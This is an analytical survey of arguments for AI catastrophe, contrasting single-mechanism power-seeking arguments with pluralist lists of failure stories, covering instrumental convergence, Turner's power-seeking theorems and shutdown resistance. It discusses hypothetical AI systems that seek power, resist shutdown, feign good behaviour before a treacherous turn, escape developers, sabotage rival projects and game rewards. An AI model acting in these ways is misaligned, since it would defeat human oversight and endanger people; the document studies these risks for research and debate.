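# Single-Mechanism and Pluralist Threat Models in Arguments about AI Catastrophe

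## Two ways of arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe

Researchers who think artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe argue for this in two broad ways. Some start from a single causal tendency and try to show that it would make disaster likely in many circumstances. Others describe several distinct ways AI could cause a catastrophe and base their case on all of them together.

The single tendency is most often the pursuit of power. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical debate by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, gives the example of an AI system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help such a system because it pays for research assistants and for computers that search for proofs. Staying switched on would help too. Both would also be useful for almost any other goal. If very capable systems act on reasons of this sort, they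 may compete with people for resources and control, and people may lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on one mechanism in this way.

Some arguments list several separate ways AI could cause a catastrophe. For example, a small group could engineer a pandemic using an AI model as its scientific adviser. A few people who control the most advanced systems could use them to seize power permanently. Even without an attack, companies and governments could hand one decision after another to AI systems until people have little influence over where their society is going. None of these scenarios requires an AI that seeks power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worked from a list of separate dangers in a 2026 essay. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) names four starting points: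 AI systems that act on the wrong goals, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, and competition to deploy AI quickly.

A *single-mechanism argument* bases the case for catastrophe on one tendency, while a *portfolio argument*, or pluralist argument, bases it on a list of possible routes, each called a *failure story*. A power-seeking AI can be one of those stories, so people who make different kinds of argument may agree that this danger is real and still disagree about how much the case has to depend on it.

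### The main terms

A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to catastrophe. According to the LessWrong forum's page on *threat models*, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wants such an account to have two parts. A development model explains how people come to build very capable general AI, and a risk model explains how that AI then causes the catastrophe. Many accounts include only the risk model. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey by DeepMind safety researchers, lists the lack of a development model as a weakness of the standard power-seeking account. Other authors use assumptions in place of a development model. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) assumes that no single actor will dominate the world and that change will stay slow enough for people to follow. A risk estimate based on such a model applies only if its assumptions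 hold.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The definition includes an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopian dictatorship. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could even be alive and prosperous but have permanently lost any real say over the future. Most disasters, including very large ones, don't meet the definition. Human populations live far apart and in different conditions, and some would probably adapt, so anyone arguing that an existential catastrophe could happen has to explain why humanity would fail to recover as well as why the disaster would occur.

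*Misalignment* means that an AI system has goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend and would not want. Thorstad (2026) shows in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that some authors apply the word to goals and others to behaviour. He also points out that even a system that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned. Evidence that developers often produce misaligned systems therefore does not show that they will produce catastrophic ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adds that misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, since outside safeguards might still contain a misaligned system.

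Misalignment can arise in training in at least two ways. One is *reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives it a reward, and the training process adjusts the system towards whatever scored well. Bales and his two co-authors describe a well-known case in which developers wanted a system to win races in a boat-racing game but rewarded it for points. It steered in circles, collecting points indefinitely.

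*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an AI system learns a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended one in new situations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Unlike the boat's failure, which came from a poorly chosen measure, this one could have happened even with a perfectly good measure, because nothing in training separated "get the coin" from "go to that place".

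*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that some means, such as survival, resources and power, serve almost any final goal, so many agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom (2012) gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues, for example, that an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it does not value its own existence. The thesis does not assume that the agent is conscious or hostile.

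Thorstad separates three claims that Bostrom's wording combines. The weakest is that power would be useful for a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue it. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad compares power to money. Money is useful to nearly everyone, and most people pursue it, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things as well. An argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, and evidence for the weaker ones does not establish it.

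### What "reliable" can mean

An argument can be called reliable because its conclusion is probably true, because the conclusion would still hold if one of the supporting claims turned out to be wrong, or because people who act on the argument will choose well. An argument can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

Suppose a householder wants to know whether the cellar will flood next spring. One neighbour argues that the snowmelt will be heavy, the levee upstream will give way, and the water will reach the house. If each step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all three happen is about 73%. A second neighbour points to four unrelated sources of water: groundwater, an old pipe, a blocked drain and a leaking tank. If each has a 25% chance of flooding the cellar, the chance that at least one does is about 68%.

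The two arguments give nearly the same probability. Then an engineer reports that the town rebuilt the levee last year, and the chance that it gives way drops from 90% to 10%. The levee argument's estimate falls to about 8%. If a plumber instead finds that the pipe is new and cannot leak, the other neighbour's estimate falls only to about 58%.

Which argument guides action better depends on what the householder can do. The levee argument identifies one structure that somebody can inspect and repair, whereas the list identifies four repairs, and making only one of them leaves most of the risk in place. But the list also gives the householder a strong reason to carry the valuables upstairs, which protects them wherever the water comes from.

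These distinctions matter in disputes about AI because people often shift from one standard to another. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay by the charity evaluator GiveWell on how it compares causes, uses "robustness" to mean roughly the odds that a view would stay stable as its holder learned more. Its example of a fragile argument is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of later revival. Hanson gave ten propositions, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of them deserved a probability of one in 100,000, the whole calculation would be far off, however carefully he had judged the other nine. The essay also distinguishes better decisions from correct beliefs, since a donor may have good grounds for choosing one charity over another without having settled how likely or valuable any particular outcome is.

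Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the instrumental convergence claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may be of little use for prediction. Without substantial information about an agent's final goals, an observer cannot always tell which of its options would bring it more power. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which are also the agents that worry people most.

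Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They use the phrase to describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not to estimate probability, so it does not mean "unlikely". The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, often in artificial settings, and more capable models have appeared since. Uuk and colleagues recommend sustained investment in testing because the harm could be irreversible and better evidence is within reach.

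### The number of mechanisms and the form of the argument

A conjunctive argument requires all its steps to hold, while a disjunctive one requires only one of several routes to occur. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a conjunction can be no more probable than its least probable condition, and a disjunction can be no less probable than its most probable one. An argument's logical form depends on which claims its conclusion requires, not on how many causal mechanisms it describes, so an argument from one mechanism need not be conjunctive, and an argument from a list of mechanisms need not be disjunctive.

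The best-known power-seeking argument combines one mechanism with a conjunctive form. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave it six premises, which Thorstad sets out: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people in high-impact ways; (5) the problem will grow until humanity has lost power altogether; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith assesses each premise assuming the earlier ones hold. Power-seeking is the only mechanism, but the argument also fails if any of the other five premises is false.

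The same mechanism can also work through many routes. Bales and colleagues describe AI systems that gain power through superior skill, for example by inventing weapons or making money on the stock market, and others that gain it through sheer numbers, because software is easy to copy. People might also hand power over, as when an army lets AI run its drones. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith observes that the classic analyses depend heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily, "via a wide variety of paths". Soares has modelled the risk from advanced AI as disjunctive.

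When many routes to catastrophe depend on a single mechanism, such as advanced AI systems seeking power on a dangerous scale, a critic who disproves the mechanism rules out every route. Disproving one route, for example by showing that no AI system could secretly make a fortune on the stock market, leaves the others open.

In Bales's polycrisis model, a catastrophe would have many causes, including cyberattacks, disinformation, the spread of biological weapons and growing concentrations of wealth and power. Bales assumes there is no insatiable agent that would conquer the world to serve its goal. The argument is conjunctive because the model leads to catastrophe only if three claims are all true: AI causes several distinct harms, the harms make each other much worse, and the combined damage is great enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. A long list of harms supports only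 the first claim.

Even when a portfolio argument is disjunctive as a whole, each story in it is usually a chain. Sienicki and Sienicki trace one from a hazardous use or failure of AI to serious effects in the world, then to their spread, the failure of attempts to stop them, a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and finally the failure of recovery. In their chain for gradual disempowerment, AI systems take over important decisions, people's real influence wears away, and the means of restoring it disappear, all without a sudden disaster. Evidence for one link does not support the whole chain. For instance, an experiment might establish that a model gives useful help to someone planning an attack with a pathogen without showing whether the attacker could make the pathogen, whether public health services would contain it, or whether humanity would recover.

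Someone judging either kind of argument can start by testing the mechanism, then list the failure stories, check whether they are really separate, and combine their probabilities. Next, they can decide how much credit to give an explanation for unifying many dangers, and the record of other fields and of actual AI failures can help with this. They choose safeguards last, and may have to do so while the threat model is still in dispute.

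## Testing an argument that rests on one mechanism

Most single-mechanism arguments about AI rely on instrumental convergence, so testing one mostly means asking how much that thesis can support. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave an early version in 2008, arguing that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives". Bostrom reports that he defined these as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom kept the idea but avoided the word "drive" because it sounds like an urge. Hardly anyone has an urge to fill out a tax return, but people with very different aims do it because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with most of those aims.

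Bostrom combines convergence with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A system could be very skilled in this sense and have counting the grains of sand on an island as its only final goal. If the thesis is true, nobody can assume that a very intelligent system will have humane goals, but convergence still offers a way to predict some of its behaviour. Besides survival and resources, Bostrom's list of convergent means includes better technology, improvements to the agent's own thinking, and keeping its final goals unchanged.

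Each item on the list needs a separate check. An agent has a reason to protect its goals because a later version of itself with other goals would stop working towards the present ones. Bostrom thinks this may matter more to software than survival does, since a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears. But he also gives exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others verify the change, so that they would trust it in a deal. Bales and colleagues describe the objection that an AI system may see self-improvement, another item on the list, as a risk to avoid if it cannot control its successor's goals.

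### The case that anyone who builds it will destroy everyone

The best-known recent argument of this kind is Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies train AI systems rather than design them part by part, that the systems therefore end up wanting things nobody chose, and that a superintelligent system with such wants would win a conflict with humanity. Rob Bensinger, their colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar case in 2023 in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. It lays out the case in ten points, which makes it easier to see what each step depends on. Bensinger uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that can reason about all the sciences.

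In the first step, Bensinger says he expects such a system to outperform human scientists almost as soon as it exists. His reasons are that evolution did not shape human brains for science, that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, and that software improves when it gets more computing power. He thinks several of these advantages would each be enough, so this step does not depend on any single one.

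The second step places the danger in plans. Suppose someone picked at random from all the plans that would succeed in creating a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Bensinger holds that carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone. The task is so hard that success usually requires knowledge and technology that can do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. People are a resource because their bodies and food are usable matter, and a threat because they could build a rival AI.

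The third step connects the thought experiment about a random plan to real systems. Bensinger thinks machine learning is on course to produce something closer to a random successful plan than to the plans of a civilisation of brilliant human scientists. He argues that human decency depends on complicated machinery in the brain, and that a system can learn to imitate people without having that machinery.

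The remaining points explain why developers would not fix the problem in time. Developers cannot see what goes on inside their systems, and they train on imperfect substitutes for what they want. Complex new software usually fails in ways its makers did not expect. Bensinger thought in April 2023 that AGI could well be five or fifteen years away and that the field was not taking the danger seriously.

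MIRI describes AI disaster as disjunctive because many paths lead to it. This fairly describes what happens after the third step, but until then the argument depends on all three of the ability, the dangerous plans and the resemblance. The resemblance matters most, because without it we can't use a fact about random plans to predict what a particular trained system will do.

### What each of Thorstad's claims needs

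Thorstad's three claims are that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow points out that the first claim cannot be false under some definitions of power. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then it is useful by definition, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody expects robots to seek those out.

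The second claim needs information about costs, risks and alternatives. Gallow could do more with a billion dollars but is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some defenders reply that a superintelligent system could acquire money or technology at much lower cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs has assumed something about the agent's desires, which orthogonality was supposed to leave open. This answer is incomplete, because greater skill also raises the chance that an attempt will succeed, which matters whatever the agent wants.

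Thorstad's comparison with bank robbery shows what the third claim adds. To predict that someone who wants money will rob a bank, one would have to know how little that person cared about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare compared with the money. Likewise, the catastrophic claim requires an agent that would accept the disempowerment of humanity in pursuit of its goals. Thorstad describes two such agents, one that gives far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment and one that values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm.

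Many authors argue that training will produce agents like these because it so often produces misaligned ones. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagines a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once. Real cases are much milder. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

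Thorstad replies that examples like these depend on very simple systems or crudely written goals. Language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the literal-minded machine in Russell's story, but weaker evidence about how a system would act, since it can describe the right action and then do something else. Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower people would have no reason to announce it.

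### A theorem about "most" goals

Informal arguments had left many people unconvinced, so some researchers tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

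A small example shows how the argument works. A robot stands in a corridor with two doors. Going through the left door shuts it off permanently. The right door leads to a hall, where it can enter a red room or a blue room and then stays there. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. We don't know how it ranks the three outcomes, so we consider every way of assigning them rewards of 3, 2 and 1.

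| Reward for being off | Reward for the red room | Reward for the blue room | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

The right door is best in four of the six orders because it leads to two of the three outcomes. If it led to 99 of 100 outcomes, it would be best in 99% of the orders.

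The proof pairs each order that favours the left door with one that favours the right. If being off is best in an order, swapping the rewards for "off" and "red" makes the red room best, and so makes the right door best. The right door is also best in the two orders that put the 3 on the blue room, which are not paired with any order that favours the left. The same swap works for any three numbers, so at least as many orders favour the right door as the left. The theorem uses "most" in this sense. For any reward function, it compares how many of the possible ways to shuffle the values among the states favour each action.

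Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well a perfect agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward in the corridor example is an independent random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hall has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

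The best action usually leads towards states with more power in this sense, but not always. In one of the paper's examples, moving towards a state with a power of 3/4 is best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. For the rest, that state is a detour, and moving towards a state with a power of 2/3 is best. The theorem is therefore a claim about the structure of an environment and isn't just true by definition.

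The paper applies the result to the video game Pac-Man. If the player turns left and meets a ghost, the game ends in a single final state, while the other directions keep thousands of lasting outcomes within reach. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal in the long run for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues conclude that avoiding shutdown is also optimal for most reward functions when shutdown closes off other outcomes in the same way.

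These proofs cover optimal agents in finite worlds that the agents can observe completely. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They do not formalize when an agent's gain in power takes power from others. They expect their main conclusions to hold in more realistic cases, but say they have not proved that superintelligent AI agents would seek power.

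Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of perfection in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). A decision procedure is retargetable, roughly, if changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. One of their toy procedures has a setting from 1 to 6, and it chooses A on setting 1 and B on the other five. It does not optimise anything, yet most of its settings lead to B. A procedure that chooses A on every setting isn't retargetable, so the result does not cover it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), brings the theorem closer to machine learning by raising the possibility that highly retargetable training procedures will eventually produce real agents that seek power over people. But the count still gives every setting equal weight, and companies don't choose their training goals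 at random.

### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

Thorstad thinks that equal weighting removes most of the theorem's predictive value. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but he would prefer to rob her if the values he puts on those two outcomes were swapped. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most of the possible shuffles of his values favour a crime. He is still no more likely to commit one, because nothing in his upbringing or moral learning resembles a random shuffle. The way an AI system learns values from large amounts of human data may not resemble one either.

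Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how a modeller divides up the outcomes. In the corridor example, a modeller could replace the off state with a wing of ten rooms that the robot can never leave, where it only counts sheep. There would then be twelve final outcomes, ten of them harmless, and the left door would be the best choice in ten-twelfths of the orders. Thorstad calls his version Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could accept this result, but then developers would have an easy way to keep AI systems out of trouble. Or the defender could say that a sensible agent would treat all ten rooms as the same outcome, but then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour in the original example too.

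Dreamland weakens the counting argument much more than it weakens Bostrom's simpler point that an agent with an unfinished job has a reason to stay on, because a robot with work to do in the blue room should still avoid the left door, however many sheep are behind it.

In the later *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner makes a related criticism of how other people use convergence. He separates instrumental convergence, the claim that most *goals* give an agent reason to take similar actions, from Bensinger's second step, the claim that most *plans* that achieve something very hard are dangerous. Turner argues that both claims need assumptions about AI psychology, meaning anything that affects how a system works out what to do next. His own theorems need such assumptions too, since they apply only to certain ways of turning goals into actions.

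Turner explains the point with the *alignment tax*, which here means how much less likely a system is to succeed if it rules out dangerous plans. The world determines the size of the tax, which is high if safe plans are rare or unreliable. Whether a system accepts that lower chance of success depends on how it chooses plans. A system that chooses plans only for their chance of success will take the dangerous one, while a system with a good safety constraint will rule it out. Turner does not conclude that advanced AI is safe, and he leaves open that training a system hard for success could, by default, produce one that picks dangerous plans.

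A commenter on Turner's post defended the claim about most plans with an analogy from physics. When someone closes a sliding door between two containers of gas, almost none of the possible arrangements have the particles crowded on one side. That is enough to predict that they won't end up that way, even though a device could in principle sort them as the door closes. The commenter was not sure that AI is like the gas. Turner replied that it is still wrong to blame the set of possible programs and ignore how people pick from it. The analogy is useful because it shows that evidence about whether training is more like ordinary mixing or the sorting device would help. The proportion of dangerous plans is a good guide only if training is more like ordinary mixing.

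### Whether the system would let people switch it off

Turner and colleagues' strongest result concerns shutdown, and Thorstad objects that it supports the wrong step of the argument. People usually cite resistance to shutdown to explain why nobody could stop an AI system that was already seeking power over humanity, but it does not explain why the system would seek that power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks whether agents would resist shutdown when it would prevent them from causing an existential catastrophe. An argument for existential risk needs agents that would do this, not just agents that sometimes avoid being turned off. Staying on may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to say what goals the agent has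 and how much weight it gives each.

One formal result, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, concerns an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or try to stop anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably try to stop the button from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered. Thorstad uses his dog to illustrate how a request can change what an agent prefers. The dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks.

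Researchers have designed agents that would accept shutdown, but Thorstad argues that the methods used make the agents considerably worse at their work. The size of the danger therefore matters in practice, because developers have to decide whether making agents accept shutdown is worth the loss of performance.

### If an agent's desires were random

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a future AI system's desires might as well be a random draw from all possible desires, an assumption Thorstad disputes. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are completely unknown. He asks whether, when Sia chooses among *n* options, rationality alone makes some option more likely than one in *n*. This threshold is low, since with ten options a chance of 11% would exceed it.

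Gallow finds that Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. The second tendency confirms part of Bostrom's list. Gallow finds no similar tendency towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement, and gives simple cases in which pursuing these would get in the way. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources delays the milk. Leaning towards having more choices later is also different from wanting power over anyone. More choices take longer to consider, and they can cause resentment among those with fewer.

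A reader objected that Sia would face many decisions in a row, so gaining control early and using it later would make sense whatever she wanted. Gallow replied by distinguishing an agent that fixes a whole plan at the start from one that decides afresh at each step, and admitted that he was not at all confident what random desires would lead to in the reader's case. Because the power-seeking story is about long sequences of action, Gallow's results weaken it less than they weaken the general thesis.

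Tarsney obtains more favourable results by defining power differently, in terms of the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If situation A offers every lottery that situation B offers and some others too, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose A, because A is never worse and is better for some goals. If A extends the range in every direction, so that the agent can do a little better at anything it might try, almost every agent with any preferences at all will choose A, and would even accept some risk to get there.

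Survival fits this pattern, at least roughly, since a surviving agent can usually do nothing and get whatever its death would have brought about. Information also fits, since an agent that learns something without giving anything up can always ignore it and act as it would have before.

But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that in such cases no ranking by power can cover every pair of situations and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers the first option, because its expected value is 1 rather than 5/6.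 An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, prefers the second option, which has an expected value of 1/2 rather than 1/3. No ranking of these two options by power would predict both agents' choices.

The problem shrinks as an agent gets close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes, because almost any agent would prefer that to most alternatives. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He thinks it would be more useful to know what such an agent would do when it was unlikely to succeed and had a lot to lose by failing.

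### What hostile surroundings change

Defenders of the power-seeking argument can also add assumptions about the agent's surroundings. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do this when replying to a critic who compared AI systems to countries, which seek power and have conflicting goals but rarely try to destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues agree that a desire for power need not be strong enough to lead to extinction. But countries restrain each other partly through deterrence, which works only between rivals of roughly comparable strength. People might be unable to deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves.

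They then describe an environment in which AI systems have much more to gain from power. Developers constantly destroy the systems and replace them with better ones, others take the products of their labour, and most of their goals go unfulfilled. A modest interest in survival could have far worse effects there than in a comfortable setting. The argument then depends on three estimates: how likely an AI system is to seek power and self-preservation at some point, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen.

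This is compatible with Tarsney's view that convergence predicts less in a complex world with many competing agents, where absolute power is out of reach and pursuing power is risky. Competition usually makes a bid for power less likely to succeed, whereas mistreatment makes the alternative worse. Tarsney allows for the second effect when he says that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless their prospects without it were already very good. A hostile environment therefore restores the incentive most clearly for an agent that is treated badly and has a real chance of success. Mistreatment alone may only produce an unhappy system that doesn't seek power.

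The reply is also less general than the original thesis. Bostrom wanted to predict behaviour across a wide range of goals and situations, while Cappelen and colleagues predict it in a bad situation that people might avoid creating. This gives developers and governments something they can change.

### A checklist

One test is whether a key word keeps the same meaning from the premises to the conclusion. The most common example is "power", which can mean having more options or having control over people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they suggested. Each has absolute power in his sense without taking any from the others. "Incentive" can mean that something would be useful to have or that it would be rational to pursue. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that even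 the claim that survival would "promote" a goal needs an explanation of what promotion is. Defenders have partly fixed this problem. Turner and colleagues and Tarsney define power exactly and prove results about it under their definitions. Getting from power in those senses to power over humanity still requires a conflict between what the agent wants and what people want, which Tarsney leaves for future work.

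The next test is whether the argument has a premise about degree. An argument may show that agents will want some power and then conclude that they will take all of it. MIRI's claim that trained systems will resemble random successful plans could fill this gap, but it is one of the most disputed parts of MIRI's case. Cappelen and colleagues accept the criticism and need convergence only to lower the probability of successful alignment by a few percentage points, as one consideration among several. That is a reasonable answer for someone who thinks the risk is substantial, but it does not support the view that catastrophe is nearly certain.

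The final test is to identify what kind of mind the argument assumes. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting result does not require a perfect optimiser. Some object that future AI systems might not have goals. Carlsmith replies that goals make systems better at complex tasks, so developers may build them in, or they may emerge in training. Eric Drexler, who has written about alternatives to AI agents, disagrees, arguing that very capable AI without such goals is both possible and desirable. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and revise the terrible ones. Bales and colleagues answer that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals.

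Defenders have done less to show which goals training will produce. Bales and colleagues want both sides to pay more attention to this question. They make the same complaint about Gallow, whose doubts about convergence also depend on an agent with randomly chosen desires.

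## Drawing up a list of separate failure stories

For several years, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contained the most detailed case for AI risk. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identifies three features of that case. Bostrom located the danger in the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to have the goals its developers intended. He assumed that superintelligent AI would probably arrive through a sudden jump in ability rather than gradual progress, and he concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely.

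Much of the argument depended on a sudden jump in capability. A system that leapt far ahead of everyone else could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to take complete control of the world. Developers could not solve alignment by trial and error, since they might not get a second try. A system that expected to become that powerful would have a reason to behave well until then and turn on people afterwards, which Bostrom called a *treacherous turn*. If progress is gradual, rivals have more time to catch up, and people are more likely to see small failures before large ones.

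AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace stopped assuming a jump but still based their arguments on the alignment problem. They argued that if advanced AI spreads through the economy before anyone has solved that problem, human values will eventually fade from prominence. Other authors added dangers unrelated to alignment: people might misuse AI, AI might make war between great powers more likely, and competition might erode what people value. None of these arguments depends on a jump. But Adamczewski thinks the added dangers would rarely be existential, and he found Christiano and Grace noncommittal about whether theirs would be. The newer arguments assume less than Bostrom's but support a weaker conclusion.

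In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Richard Ngo wrote that he came away from a conference with at least six serious arguments that he had previously taken for facets of one idea. A person could accept any one of them and reject the rest, though Ngo admitted that they overlapped a good deal.

The case had more arguments but was no better tested. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny. According to FHI's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he found some of the newer ones plausible but fragile, and hard to evaluate because nobody had yet set them out at length. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he was also fairly confident that people around him expected a sudden jump less than they had three years earlier.

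Opinions of this kind can reverse. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI was already producing much of Anthropic's code and might be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help. That would be a reason to keep Bostrom's story on the list alongside those written to replace it.

Writers have built lists of failure stories in three ways. Some describe several routes to catastrophe, any one of which would be enough. Others describe harms that people could survive separately but perhaps not together. Amodei argues that the case for worrying about misalignment doesn't need a specific story.

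### Routes that would each be enough

Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), starts from the standard story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He looks beyond this story because people who concentrate on one scenario are likely to miss others. Critics can also fairly object that a single scenario contains many details, each of which could turn out to be wrong.

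Sotala's method is to take the standard story apart and ask what else could fill each place in it.

| In the standard story | Some of Sotala's alternatives |
|---|---|
| The AI becomes superintelligent | It is very good at one dangerous thing, such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people |
| It escapes from its developers | They release it for profit, on principle, in desperation or because they trust it, or they keep it confined but follow all its advice |
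| It waits until it can take over the world | It acts early, for fear that a rival AI will act first |
| There is one AI | There are several |

Different choices produce very different scenarios. In one, many developers build AI systems that are not especially capable. Each system calculates that it will probably fail if it turns on people now, but that its chances will be even worse if it waits until a stronger rival appears. Several of them attack and do enormous damage before people contain them. In another, Google follows the recommendations of an AI adviser that has made it very successful. The adviser steers the company into increasingly questionable actions and sabotages other AI projects, until Google dominates the world. Stronger safeguards against escape might help in the first scenario, but they would do nothing in the second, because the adviser never needs to escape.

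The scenarios also differ in severity. Sotala includes disasters that would kill ten million people or more without ending humanity's prospects. He thinks such a disaster could contribute to an existential one by throwing institutions into turmoil just as another dangerous project begins.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two stories of failure. The first begins with the difference between goals that people can measure and goals that they can't. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade somebody to vote for Alice, because it can count the votes, but it can't learn that way to help somebody work out whether Alice would make a good representative. Machine learning makes people much better at pursuing measurable goals, and society drifts towards whatever it can measure. Police forces, for example, bring down the number of reported crimes, eventually by hiding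 failures and suppressing complaints.

At first people notice and correct flaws in the measures. As the systems become more complicated, people need AI to make the corrections, and that AI is also working towards something measurable. A country that slows down falls behind the others. People do get richer for a while, so informed observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone sees that it has. Eventually people lose any real ability to influence where their society is going.

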